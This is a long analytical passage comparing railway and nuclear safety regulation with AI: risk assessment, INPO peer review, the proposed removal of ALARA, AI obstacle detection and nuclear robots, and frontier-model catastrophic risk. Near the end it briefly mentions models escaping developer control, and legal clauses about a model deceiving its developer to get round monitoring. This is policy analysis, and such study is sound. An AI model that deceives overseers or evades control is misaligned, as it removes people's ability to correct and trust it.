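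A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it needs electricity to pump cooling water. Suppose a plant loses its supply from the grid once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two backup generators, which fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If they do, the crew has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to restore power before the core overheats.

| After the grid supply fails | Calculation | Times per year | Result |
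|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.999 | 0.04995 | Core stays cool |
| Both generators fail, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 0.000045 | Core stays cool |
| Both generators fail, power does not return in time | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.000005 | Core damage |

The last line is 5 in a million a year, or once in 200,000 years, which is 5 per cent of the benchmark for core damage. A real assessment adds up many such sequences, including leaks, fires and earthquakes.

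The weak point is the figure for the generators. Suppose each one fails about 3 times in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.03 × 0.03 of cases, or about 1 in 1,000. But two generators in one basement can flood together, and two from the same maker can share a faulty part. If some shared cause disables both 9 times in 1,000, their combined failure rate rises to about 1 in 100. Core damage from this sequence becomes ten times as likely, at 5 in 100,000 a year, which is half the benchmark. In 1985 the advisory committee supported a principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10 per cent of any goal. The same plant meets that limit if the generators fail independently, but exceeds it about fivefold if they have this shared cause of failure.

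At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami flooded most of the generators and wrecked the equipment that the crews needed to restore power. Every step in the tree failed for the same underlying reason, so an analyst who multiplied the three probabilities as if they were independent would have calculated far too low a probability for the accident.

Analysts can include shared causes of failure only if they think of them. The advisory committee warned in 1987 of "inevitable incompleteness", poor data and an imperfect understanding of the physics. It also noted that the methods of the time mostly assessed a plant's design and did little to measure how well people ran it. The Commission excluded sabotage from its 1983 version of the goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. That gap would matter at least as much for AI models, because people deliberately misuse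 them.

### Predictions and melted cores

The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed for the government. His team analysed two American plants of different designs and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with other risks, including falling meteors, and made the danger look very small.

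The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the study had left out ways for equipment to fail together and that its results were stated with far too much confidence. The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 Lewis's group endorsed the method and recommended wider use of it, but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, about ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island.

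The Three Mile Island accident supported one of Rasmussen's findings. His team had concluded that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on, and the accident was a small leak that operators made worse.

The later record is a rough test of Rasmussen's headline rate. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so his rate implies one core melt. There have been five, excluding partial melts at a few small early reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. If melts were independent and happened at his rate, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4 per cent. But the three at Fukushima had a common cause. If they count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is about 8 per cent.

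This suggests that the estimate was too optimistic for the world's reactors, though Chernobyl was a Soviet design very different from the two plants in the study. The American record is less informative. The United States has had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, and at Rasmussen's rate the chance of at least one in that time is about 22 per cent, so the record does not refute the estimate. Railway inspectors can count how many drivers pass red signals every year. Core melts are so rare that decades of experience have not settled whether the 1975 estimate was right, and experience cannot be used to check a goal of once in a million years.

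### The industry polices itself

The owners of American reactors concluded after Three Mile Island that an accident at one company's plant could ruin them all, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, and Bhardwaj uses the same image for AI companies.

INPO continuously collects operating data from its members and sends teams to their plants. A peer review typically takes about two weeks and happens roughly every two years. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like. They watch crews at work, follow maintenance jobs and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. The company's chief executive and the heads of the other companies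 see the grade, but the public does not. Insurers also consider a plant's standing with INPO.

INPO's secrecy has much the same purpose as the confidentiality of witness statements to Britain's rail investigators. But the rail investigators publish their findings, while outsiders have little way to check INPO's.

People who have seen INPO's work from the inside rate it highly. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These benefits give utilities a commercial reason to cooperate, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about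 $10 million, according to Jeff Place, an INPO vice-president.

The United States has not had another core melt, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves. INPO's reviews have missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the cooling water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

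In 2026 INPO faced a different difficulty, getting developers of new reactors to join. Camacho found that, as of April, only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for new types of reactor, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics thought it "too early" to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy did not rule it out, and the other four gave an unclear answer or none.

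Their hesitation is partly practical. INPO developed its methods around large conventional reactors, and many of the newcomers have only designs on paper. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, also thinks that people who have not seen INPO improve a plant's reliability are more likely to see it as red tape. The newcomers probably also fear shared ruin less. In 1979 the utilities had billions of dollars in plants that a public backlash could close, whereas a startup that has never run a reactor has less to lose and a stronger need to save money.

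Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is reasonable for utilities that have submitted to INPO's oversight for decades, but it does not cover companies outside INPO. INPO has also always worked alongside a regulator whose rules are compulsory, which matters for anyone using it as a model for AI.

### Doses too small to count the victims

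Nearly everyone in these arguments regards a core melt as a failure, but they disagree much more about radiation doses too small to make anyone noticeably ill.

High doses of radiation cause burns and radiation sickness, but only above certain thresholds, so a dose limit below those thresholds prevents them. With cancer, by contrast, the dose affects how likely a person is to develop the disease. Under the *linear no-threshold model*, the extra risk is proportional to the dose, however small, so no dose is entirely safe.

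Regulators measure dose in rem or millirem (thousandths of a rem). A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem. American rules allow a nuclear plant to expose a member of the public to 100 millirem a year and a worker to 5,000 millirem (5 rem).

An example shows why the model is so hard to test. A common estimate is 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 *person-rem*, the sum of everyone's doses. If a million people each receive 100 millirem, the total is 100,000 person-rem and the model predicts 50 deaths. In its proposed rule, the NRC cites an estimate that about 20 per cent of Americans will die of solid cancers anyway, which is 200,000 people in this group. That number would typically vary by about 400 in either direction by chance alone, so counting deaths could not reveal the extra 50. Doctors could not tell which patients they were either.

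The best evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Their cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose down to roughly 10 rem, below which the pattern cannot be distinguished from statistical noise. The linear model assumes that this relationship continues down to zero. Cells can repair damaged DNA, so the true risk at low doses may be smaller than the model predicts. Some people think small doses are even good for health. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions on those grounds to abandon the model, raise the limit for workers to 10 rem and let the public receive as much. It rejected them in 2021 because no authoritative scientific body supported the idea as a basis for regulation.

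If every dose carries some risk, staying just below the limit is not enough. That is the reasoning behind ALARA, the rule that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". Like the British ALARP duty, ALARA allows for cost, so a plant must make a reasonable effort to reduce exposure but need not spend unlimited sums to avoid a dose.

### The proposal to drop ALARA

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA. According to Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, the order described them as lacking a "sound scientific basis" and objected to requiring plants to guard against radiation below natural levels. Natural sources give the average American about 300 millirem a year, three times the public limit. The comparison is of some use in showing how small the doses are. But under the linear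 model natural radiation also causes some cancers, and people cannot avoid most of it, so its presence does not justify letting a company add more.

The Energy Department, which oversees its own reactors and those in the pilot programme, acted first. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it removed ALARA in January 2026 and adopted no direct replacement. Zhang adds that the department did this without a public rulemaking.

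The NRC announced its own proposal on 1 July 2026 and published it two weeks later. The proposal's scientific conclusions went against the order. The NRC found that no better model was ready for use and that there was no scientific consensus on a threshold below which radiation does not cause cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis, which concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit for workers. It therefore kept the linear model as the basis for its standards and declined to treat every dose below the limit as harmless.

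The NRC nevertheless proposed to remove ALARA. It argues that, in practice, "reasonable" has no clear stopping point, inspectors may apply it inconsistently, and companies have come to reduce doses whenever they can. Many spend far more to avoid a unit of dose than the NRC's own guidance suggests. The proposal would substitute a "graded approach", in which particular doses trigger particular duties. Above 0.1 rem a year, a worker must have radiation training. Above 0.5 rem, the employer must monitor that worker's dose. Below the 5-rem limit, a company could show that a further precaution costs too much, and the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable ceiling. At an estimated 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that is about $10 million for each death prevented.

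The proposal would keep the general dose limits but contains exceptions to them, although the NRC (2026) stressed in its announcement that the existing limits would remain. Workers could exceed some annual limits under a planned extension if their doses stayed within a multi-year limit. Plants could apply for higher public limits case by case. The proposal would also raise a figure for radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary. According to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026), an NRC official told a public meeting that the 25 millirem was a threshold for reporting and that plants would still have to monitor releases down to zero.

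Supporters argue that vague rules slow down new reactors and can make workers less safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) quotes Justin Friedman, a nuclear consultant, calling ALARA a "moving target". Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing because the air is slightly radioactive. The worker moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than the radiation. The American Nuclear Society thinks that a rule for balancing costs and benefits has turned into one for minimising doses.

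The critics' best answer is that these faults lie in how people apply ALARA, and that the NRC could fix them without abolishing it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants ALARA improved and points out that it already allows trade-offs. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to clarify "reasonable". The NRC considered doing so but concluded that a clarification would not last. Five years earlier, when it rejected the petitions, it had defended ALARA on the ground that a plant need take only reasonable measures. It still accepts that description of the rule but now thinks practice has departed from it.

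Higley also thinks the United States may need to adopt the international dose limit for workers if it drops ALARA. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive no more than 2 rem a year on average, while the American limit is 5. The NRC had earlier seen no need to lower its limit, partly because workers were receiving much less than 5 rem anyway. But ALARA was in force at the time, so removing it would weaken the case for keeping the limit at 5 rem.

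The NRC and the industry expect doses to stay low because work in more radioactive areas is slow and expensive. The proposal would let existing plants carry on as before, and they may well do so. In that case, the benefits would be modest too. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that the whole industry would save about $9.5 million a year, less than Place's figure for recovering from one simple emergency shutdown. The analysis leaves some benefits unquantified, and designers of new reactors might gain more if they could plan around fixed numbers. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that ALARA is a major obstacle to nuclear power.

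The rule is not yet final. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 31 August as the close of public comments and 17 February 2027 as the expected date of the final version. Participants in the public meeting complained that 45 days was too short for changes of this scope. The timeline also includes a planned rule to rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that drafted the first safety goals.

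### Britain's taskforce and the demand for electricity

A British government taskforce has made the same complaint about excessive caution as the Trump administration. In November 2025 the taskforce, led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, concluded that nuclear regulation had become heavier than the risks warranted. It described overlapping regulators and cautious companies spending large sums to reduce risks that were already small, and it wanted clearer guidance on when a risk is low enough. The government that appointed it was keen to build reactors, so the conclusion was convenient. But the taskforce reached it in a country with ALARP, different regulators and a different party in power, which makes it more likely that a duty to do whatever is "reasonable" tends to grow stricter over time.

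Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, two safety specialists, worry more about the opposite error. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, they argue that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to supply AI data centres with power, and are using talk of an AI race to justify it. The NRC's proposal gives them some support, since it lists global competition in energy-intensive technologies such as artificial intelligence among the reasons for "urgent action". This suggests that the timing owes more to the demand for electricity than to new findings about radiation, though the proposal's criticisms of ALARA may still be valid. Some politicians are loosening nuclear regulation partly to support AI, even as others hold it up as a model for regulating AI.

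Both sides of the ALARA dispute would call a fatal cancer a harm and a core meltdown unacceptable. They disagree about how likely a small dose is to cause cancer, how much to spend to avoid the dose, and whether the dose itself should count as a failure. Suppose a worker receives 50 millirem that a $50 shield would have prevented. At $5,200 per person-rem, avoiding that dose is worth $260, so under ALARA the plant should have bought the shield. Under the proposed rule, the plant would have done nothing wrong, because 50 millirem is below even the level at which training becomes compulsory.

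## AI used inside railways and nuclear plants

Railway companies and nuclear operators are trying out AI on their own equipment. These uses change only the technology and keep a definition of failure that everyone accepts. A train that hits a person on the track has failed, whether a driver or a camera was monitoring the line. People who doubt that safety regulation suits AI often treat two obstacles as one. Some AI harms are contested, and AI is hard to *assure*, meaning that engineers struggle to produce good evidence that it is safe. The first obstacle is largely absent inside railways and nuclear plants, so researchers can see there how serious the second is on its own.

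### Railway AI and its standards

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the French train manufacturer Alstom, report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways so far use AI only for tasks that are not critical to safety. Their examples include neural networks that predict when points and track circuits (which detect trains) will need maintenance, and image software that recognises signals or finds defects in wheels. They also consider using AI to detect obstacles on the track, which railways do not do at present because lives would depend on the answer.

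A railway safety function must reach one of four *safety integrity levels*, which limit how often the function may fail dangerously. Level 3 means less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, and level 4, the strictest, less than one in 100 million. On the Copenhagen metro, door control is at level 3 and speed control at level 4. The levels come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and its railway counterparts. Among newer documents on AI itself, ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety-related systems, ISO/IEC 24029 covers how well a neural network performs when its inputs are disturbed, and a 2025 German specification explains how to define the conditions in which a railway AI system may operate. The EU AI Act also classes many railway uses of AI as high-risk.

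Lefebvre Renard and colleagues find that the existing documents still do not explain how to qualify AI for a safety-critical railway function. The older standards were written for software that people write line by line. One common check measures how much of the code the tests run, which reveals little about a neural network because its behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. The newer documents offer methods but no clear route to approval. Software that highlights which parts of an image influenced a decision is not enough, because it only approximates how the model reached the decision and can mislead. For now, the researchers fully trust only explanations from models simple enough for an engineer to follow. Alstom's staff have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since the company would presumably like to sell more advanced systems.

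### Detecting an obstacle on the track

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) worked through this task for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 kilometres an hour. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when something is on it. They set the limit at one such error in 10 million hours (level 3), reasoning that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

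Besides a failure rate, the regime requires the designer to state the operating conditions, such as speed, light and weather, and to provide a fallback, such as braking, for when the system leaves those conditions or detects a fault in itself. Gleirscher and colleagues think engineers can certify the braking and the fallback by conventional methods; the difficult part is recognising obstacles.

The obvious way to demonstrate a failure rate is to run the system and count failures. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of *p* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*pT*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, testers need that chance to be 5 per cent or less. *pT* must then be at least about 3, so the system must run for about 3/*p* hours without a failure.

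- For one failure in 1,000 hours, the test takes 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous running.
- For one failure in 100 million hours, it takes 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years. A thousand trains running day and night would need 34 years.

Those figures assume a perfect record. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from about 3/*p* to 4.7/*p*.

Conventional signalling software would also take 34,000 years to verify by testing alone, so engineers rely on how they built it. They write down what the software must do for every input, trace each requirement to a piece of code, test the extreme values and infer that the software behaves predictably in between.

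The safety consultancy Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains why this approach does not work for a learned component. Engineers use machine learning because they cannot write out the complete rule that ordinary software would need for, say, recognising a person in an image. The training data takes the place of the specification, and nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of the network. Defects can also occur far from the extreme values, so good results on two similar images do not guarantee a good result on a third. Adelard concludes that it is "currently infeasible" for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software.

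Testers can reduce the burden by counting obstacles instead of hours. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours. A limit of one missed obstacle in 10 million hours then allows the system to miss one obstacle in 1,000. Testers could stage 3,000 obstacles, and a run without a miss would support the claim that the system meets this limit. But the result would hold only if the staged obstacles resembled those that trains will meet in service, including obstacles at night, in fog and of kinds the testers did not anticipate.

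Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the integrity levels with the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The accuracy figures are per image and the integrity levels are failure rates per hour, so the same conversion is needed to compare them. If one obstacle appeared every 10,000 hours, a system that missed one obstacle in 100 would exceed the level 3 limit tenfold, which is a large gap but much smaller than the one between the raw figures.

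Gleirscher and colleagues try to close the gap with better sampling and redundancy. They propose grouping images into classes so that the network treats all images in a class alike, then drawing random test images until every class has appeared. If many images fit no class, the engineers must retrain the network. The design also pairs the neural network with conventional image processing, and the train acts as if there is an obstacle when either reports one. Three such pairs feed a final vote. Under their assumptions, the whole system meets the limit of one error in 10 million hours, even with cameras as its only sensors.

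The most questionable assumption is that the two halves of a pair fail independently. Fog could obscure the view of both cameras at once, much as one flood can disable both of a reactor's backup generators. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for independence and suggest adding radar and laser sensors, which would help with fog. But each added sensor can also raise false alarms that stop the train unnecessarily.

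### The driver as a benchmark

European law offers a way round part of this problem. A company can follow an accepted code of practice, estimate the risk explicitly, or compare the new system with an existing one that has an acceptable safety record. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a human driver can serve as the existing system.

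Train drivers set a modest standard for AI to meet. Tagiew and Balaji cite accident data from one European region suggesting that drivers can avoid about 28 per cent of collisions with obstacles in good visibility and 12 per cent in all conditions. In German field trials, drivers typically spotted a person at 240 metres by day and at less than 60 metres by night, but a fast train needs a much greater distance to stop. A driver may therefore see an obstacle and still hit it, so the percentages depend on stopping distance as well as eyesight.

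To provide better data, Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers, who sounded the horn in a simulator when they saw a coloured cube on or near the track. The data give reaction times but not the number of cubes that drivers missed, so they do not yet provide a human failure rate to compare with a camera's.

The two approaches could lead to different decisions. A camera system slightly better than a driver might pass the comparison but fall far short of level 3. Someone who wants fewer deaths soon could reasonably approve it, while someone who thinks a machine should meet a higher standard than a tired driver at night could refuse. Both would count a collision as a failure, but they would differ on how much risk is tolerable.

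### A robot in a nuclear storage pond

British nuclear sites store spent fuel in ponds under more than ten metres of water. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI-equipped robot that surveys one of these ponds. ONR and Sellafield, the company that runs Britain's largest nuclear site, commented on the work.

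The safety case has the usual British structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is that the robot is adequately safe for its task. The operator must show that it compared the robot with other options, found the hazards, derived safety requirements from them and built a design that meets those requirements. It must also show that the robot will work within the site's safety management system and comply with relevant standards. The worked example is a collision with the pond's walls or contents, with an estimated dose to a person of less than 2 millisieverts (200 millirem).

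Their first method of preventing harm leaves the AI out of the protective system. Whiskers around the robot press switches when they touch something, and the switches open relays that cut the power to the propellers. The robot cannot steer away from the obstacle, but it stops however badly its AI performs. This system has few parts, so engineers can estimate its reliability by standard methods. The AI still has to work reasonably well, because constant bumping would wear out the switches or tempt operators to disable them, and a disabled safeguard is no use, as the Southall crash showed.

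The second method lets the robot steer away from obstacles. A neural network looks for them, but the safety case relies on a separate ultrasonic or laser sensor, not on the network. The robot then uses written rules to choose its response, and a program can check mathematically that the rules avoid a collision. Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that operators could use the whiskers at once, but in 2023 the tools for the second method existed only as academic software.

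The example is encouraging, but it is easy to read too much into it. The robot does not exist, and the safety case has gaps where its documents would go. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) found few published safety cases for AI in such industries, and the two it cited both concerned hypothetical systems. The robot is also slow, and stopping makes it safe. Whiskers would not work on the front of a train because they would detect a person far too late for the train to stop.

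### What nuclear regulators have found

ONR has since examined more concrete proposals in a *regulatory sandbox*, an exercise in which a regulator and companies work through a new technology before wider use. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers seven months of work with four nuclear companies.

In one proposal, AI would inspect weld radiographs first. A radiographer would then review every image in which the AI found a defect that needed action, but only a sample of those it cleared. The target is the current industry standard of a 90 per cent chance of detecting a serious defect, with 95 per cent confidence. By the 3/*p* rule, a developer could show this with about 30 defective welds if the AI found every defect. Nuclear manufacturing produces few bad welds, so even 30 may be hard to collect, and developers may need artificial examples.

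In another proposal, AI would identify particular items in radioactive waste so that operators could separate intermediate-level from low-level waste. It currently detects about 80 per cent of these items, while the manual process makes no errors in classifying waste. A gamma detector without AI would check the items that the AI identified. According to ONR, the detector would catch items that the AI had picked out wrongly but might not catch those it had overlooked. The weld proposal has a similar weakness, because nobody would recheck most of the images that the AI clears. ONR recognises that missed defects are a safety risk and that companies may need other ways to catch them.

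ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would conflict with British regulation, but stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position and that much depends on the detailed design. It also thinks Britain's goal-setting law suits AI better than detailed rules would. That is plausible, since a company may propose any safeguard it can justify, but it must then produce the evidence that Adelard finds hard to obtain. The government funded the project to encourage the use of AI, and ONR has a duty to help the industry grow, so its optimism needs more evidence from working systems.

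The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran an international exercise on AI that monitors live data from a power station for anomalies. Regulators from Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Spain and the United States supported it. According to the OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that where the safety stakes are high, an AI system needs good, representative data and several independent layers of protection as well as the ability to explain its output. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that one layer could be a fixed set of rules or a physics model that checks the AI's output. Participants especially wanted independent layers when they considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits.

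### Difficulties that agreement leaves

Even when people agree on which accidents to prevent, they still have to decide what counts as an error by the AI component. Everyone wants the train to avoid people, but the camera system also has to deal with a deer beside the track or a plastic bag blowing across it. If the train stops for every bag, the railway will not run. Adelard notes that requirements for AI are often so general that nobody has clearly defined what it means for the component to fail. Railway engineers can settle most such cases without disagreeing about values, but there are a great many, and someone must label the training images to match each decision.

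Evidence about an AI system also goes out of date quickly. Engineers can usually confine a fix in ordinary software to one part, but retraining a network to correct one mistake can alter its behaviour on every input. Adelard therefore expects most changes to require retesting the whole model. ONR is somewhat less strict and wants companies to retest in proportion to the effect of each change. That would save effort, but it requires companies to predict the effect, which Adelard considers infeasible for all but the simplest models.

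A human supervisor is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right, and they may have only seconds to act when it goes wrong. Adelard warns that companies can use the supervisor as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors that nobody could reasonably have caught.

Railways and nuclear sites can use an unreliable AI component if something simpler limits the damage. Adelard expects most successful safety cases to work this way, and thinks fully autonomous AI is likely to be acceptable only where it does not affect safety or where outside constraints, such as an enclosed space, limit what it can do. But the safeguard must be able to detect danger. A switch can detect contact with a wall because contact is a physical event with an agreed meaning. Where people disagree about whether an output is harmful, engineers would have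 to decide whose judgment to build into the safeguard before they could test whether it works.

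## Catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models

On a railway or in a storage pond, engineers can guard against an unreliable AI component with something simpler, such as a switch or a brake. Frontier models mostly work without such protection. Huge numbers of people use them for purposes that nobody listed in advance, and the worst harms people fear are far greater than a derailment. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or escape its developer's control. Disagreement about these risks is hardly about values, because mass death is as clear a failure as a reactor meltdown. People disagree about how likely such a disaster is and what a company must show before anyone should believe that its model is safe.

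### Forecasts that stay apart

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10 per cent. These answers are inconsistent, since an outcome cannot be less likely than one of the ways of reaching it. This suggests that many respondents had no firm figure in mind.

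The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. After months of debate, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to spend weeks on each other's arguments. The worried group ended at about 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at about 0.1 per cent, close to where they had started. Both groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates together, but even the best candidate would have closed only a small part of the gap.

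These forecasters agreed on what would count as a catastrophe but disagreed about how likely one was. Evidence should be able to settle that kind of disagreement, but they expected that most of the evidence due in the next few years would not change their minds.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distrust such numbers altogether. They argue that forecasters of extinction by AI have neither a record of similar events, as insurers have for car crashes, nor a tested theory, as astronomers have for the paths of asteroids. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to spread over decades, because organisations change slowly, and they think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. The most speculative risk they discuss, in their view, is a catastrophe caused by a model pursuing aims its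 makers did not intend.

Their criticism of the numbers is fair, but it does not show that the risk is small. If nobody can estimate the risk, a figure of 0.1 per cent is no better supported than one of 10 per cent.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators in California and New York have avoided the question of likelihood by basing their laws on harms that can be counted. California's law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) limits this to three kinds of model behaviour: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a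 cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the phrase "more than fifty people". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two laws define catastrophic risk the same way.

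The death threshold is a judgement. An earlier draft of the Californian bill used more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and researchers writing about frontier models often mean tens of thousands of deaths. People who disagree about the figure can still agree on whether an incident exceeded it, which is what a failure criterion needs. Deciding whether the model "materially" contributed will be harder. If a poisoner consulted both a chatbot and a textbook, a court would have to decide how much the chatbot helped. Both laws exclude information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

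They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. If a frontier model contributed to 60 deaths in a lawful federal operation, those deaths would be excluded, even though they would be just as easy to count as any others. As with the Victorian shunters, legislators had to decide which agreed harms the regime should cover.

Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

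- someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

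Only the deception clause covers an event that does no harm. The catastrophe clause can cover property damage without injuries, but only if the damage exceeds $1 billion. According to another California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". By contrast, Britain's 1871 railway law required companies to report any collision involving a passenger train, even if nobody was hurt. The difference matters more for AI, because a regulator who waits for deaths from a very rare kind of disaster will have almost nothing to learn from until one happens.

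Neither law sets a tolerability threshold. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it uses outside assessors. It must follow the framework and may not make materially false statements about it. A company that set a lax threshold and kept to it would probably comply with this part of the law. Developers must also send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a company may use its most capable models internally long before it sells them.

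### A safety case for a frontier model

Some researchers want more than a published plan. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose that a developer prepare a safety case before a major decision such as releasing a model. An independent reviewer would check the case, and the company's board or a regulator would then decide. The reviewer would start by assuming that the model is unsafe, and the developer would have to argue otherwise. The case must conclude that the risk is acceptable, so showing that staff had run the latest tests would not be enough.

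Buhl and colleagues sketch such a case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. They stress that the case is an illustration and might not be adequate even for a near-term system.

The top claim is that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which the sketch defines as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it has not crossed any of a set of "red lines", meaning capabilities that would make a catastrophe possible. The evidence includes a report on how the developer looked for risks, named experts' views on where the red lines should lie, test results, and a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

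Models often become more capable after release, as users find better prompts and attach new tools. The sketch therefore includes a safety margin for one year of such improvement and for some further training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

A limit of 1 in 10 million a year is a hundredth of the NRC's working limit for a large early release from a reactor, though most such releases would probably kill far fewer than 1,000 people. Nobody could show that a model meets the 1-in-10-million limit by watching it run. Under the 3/*p* rule that applies to trains, that would take 30 million years without a catastrophe. Running a million copies for 30 years would not help much, because the copies share the same flaws and the world around them keeps changing.

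A regulator who adopted the threshold would not have to decide whether the superforecasters or the specialists were right, because the average system would fail on either group's estimate. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, comes to about 5 in 100,000 a year, which is 500 times the limit in the sketch. The specialists' 3 per cent is nearly 4,000 times the limit. These estimates cover all AI systems together, whereas the limit applies to one. But even if a hundred systems shared the superforecasters' risk equally, each would have five times the permitted risk. The estimates are also for an outcome much worse than 1,000 deaths.

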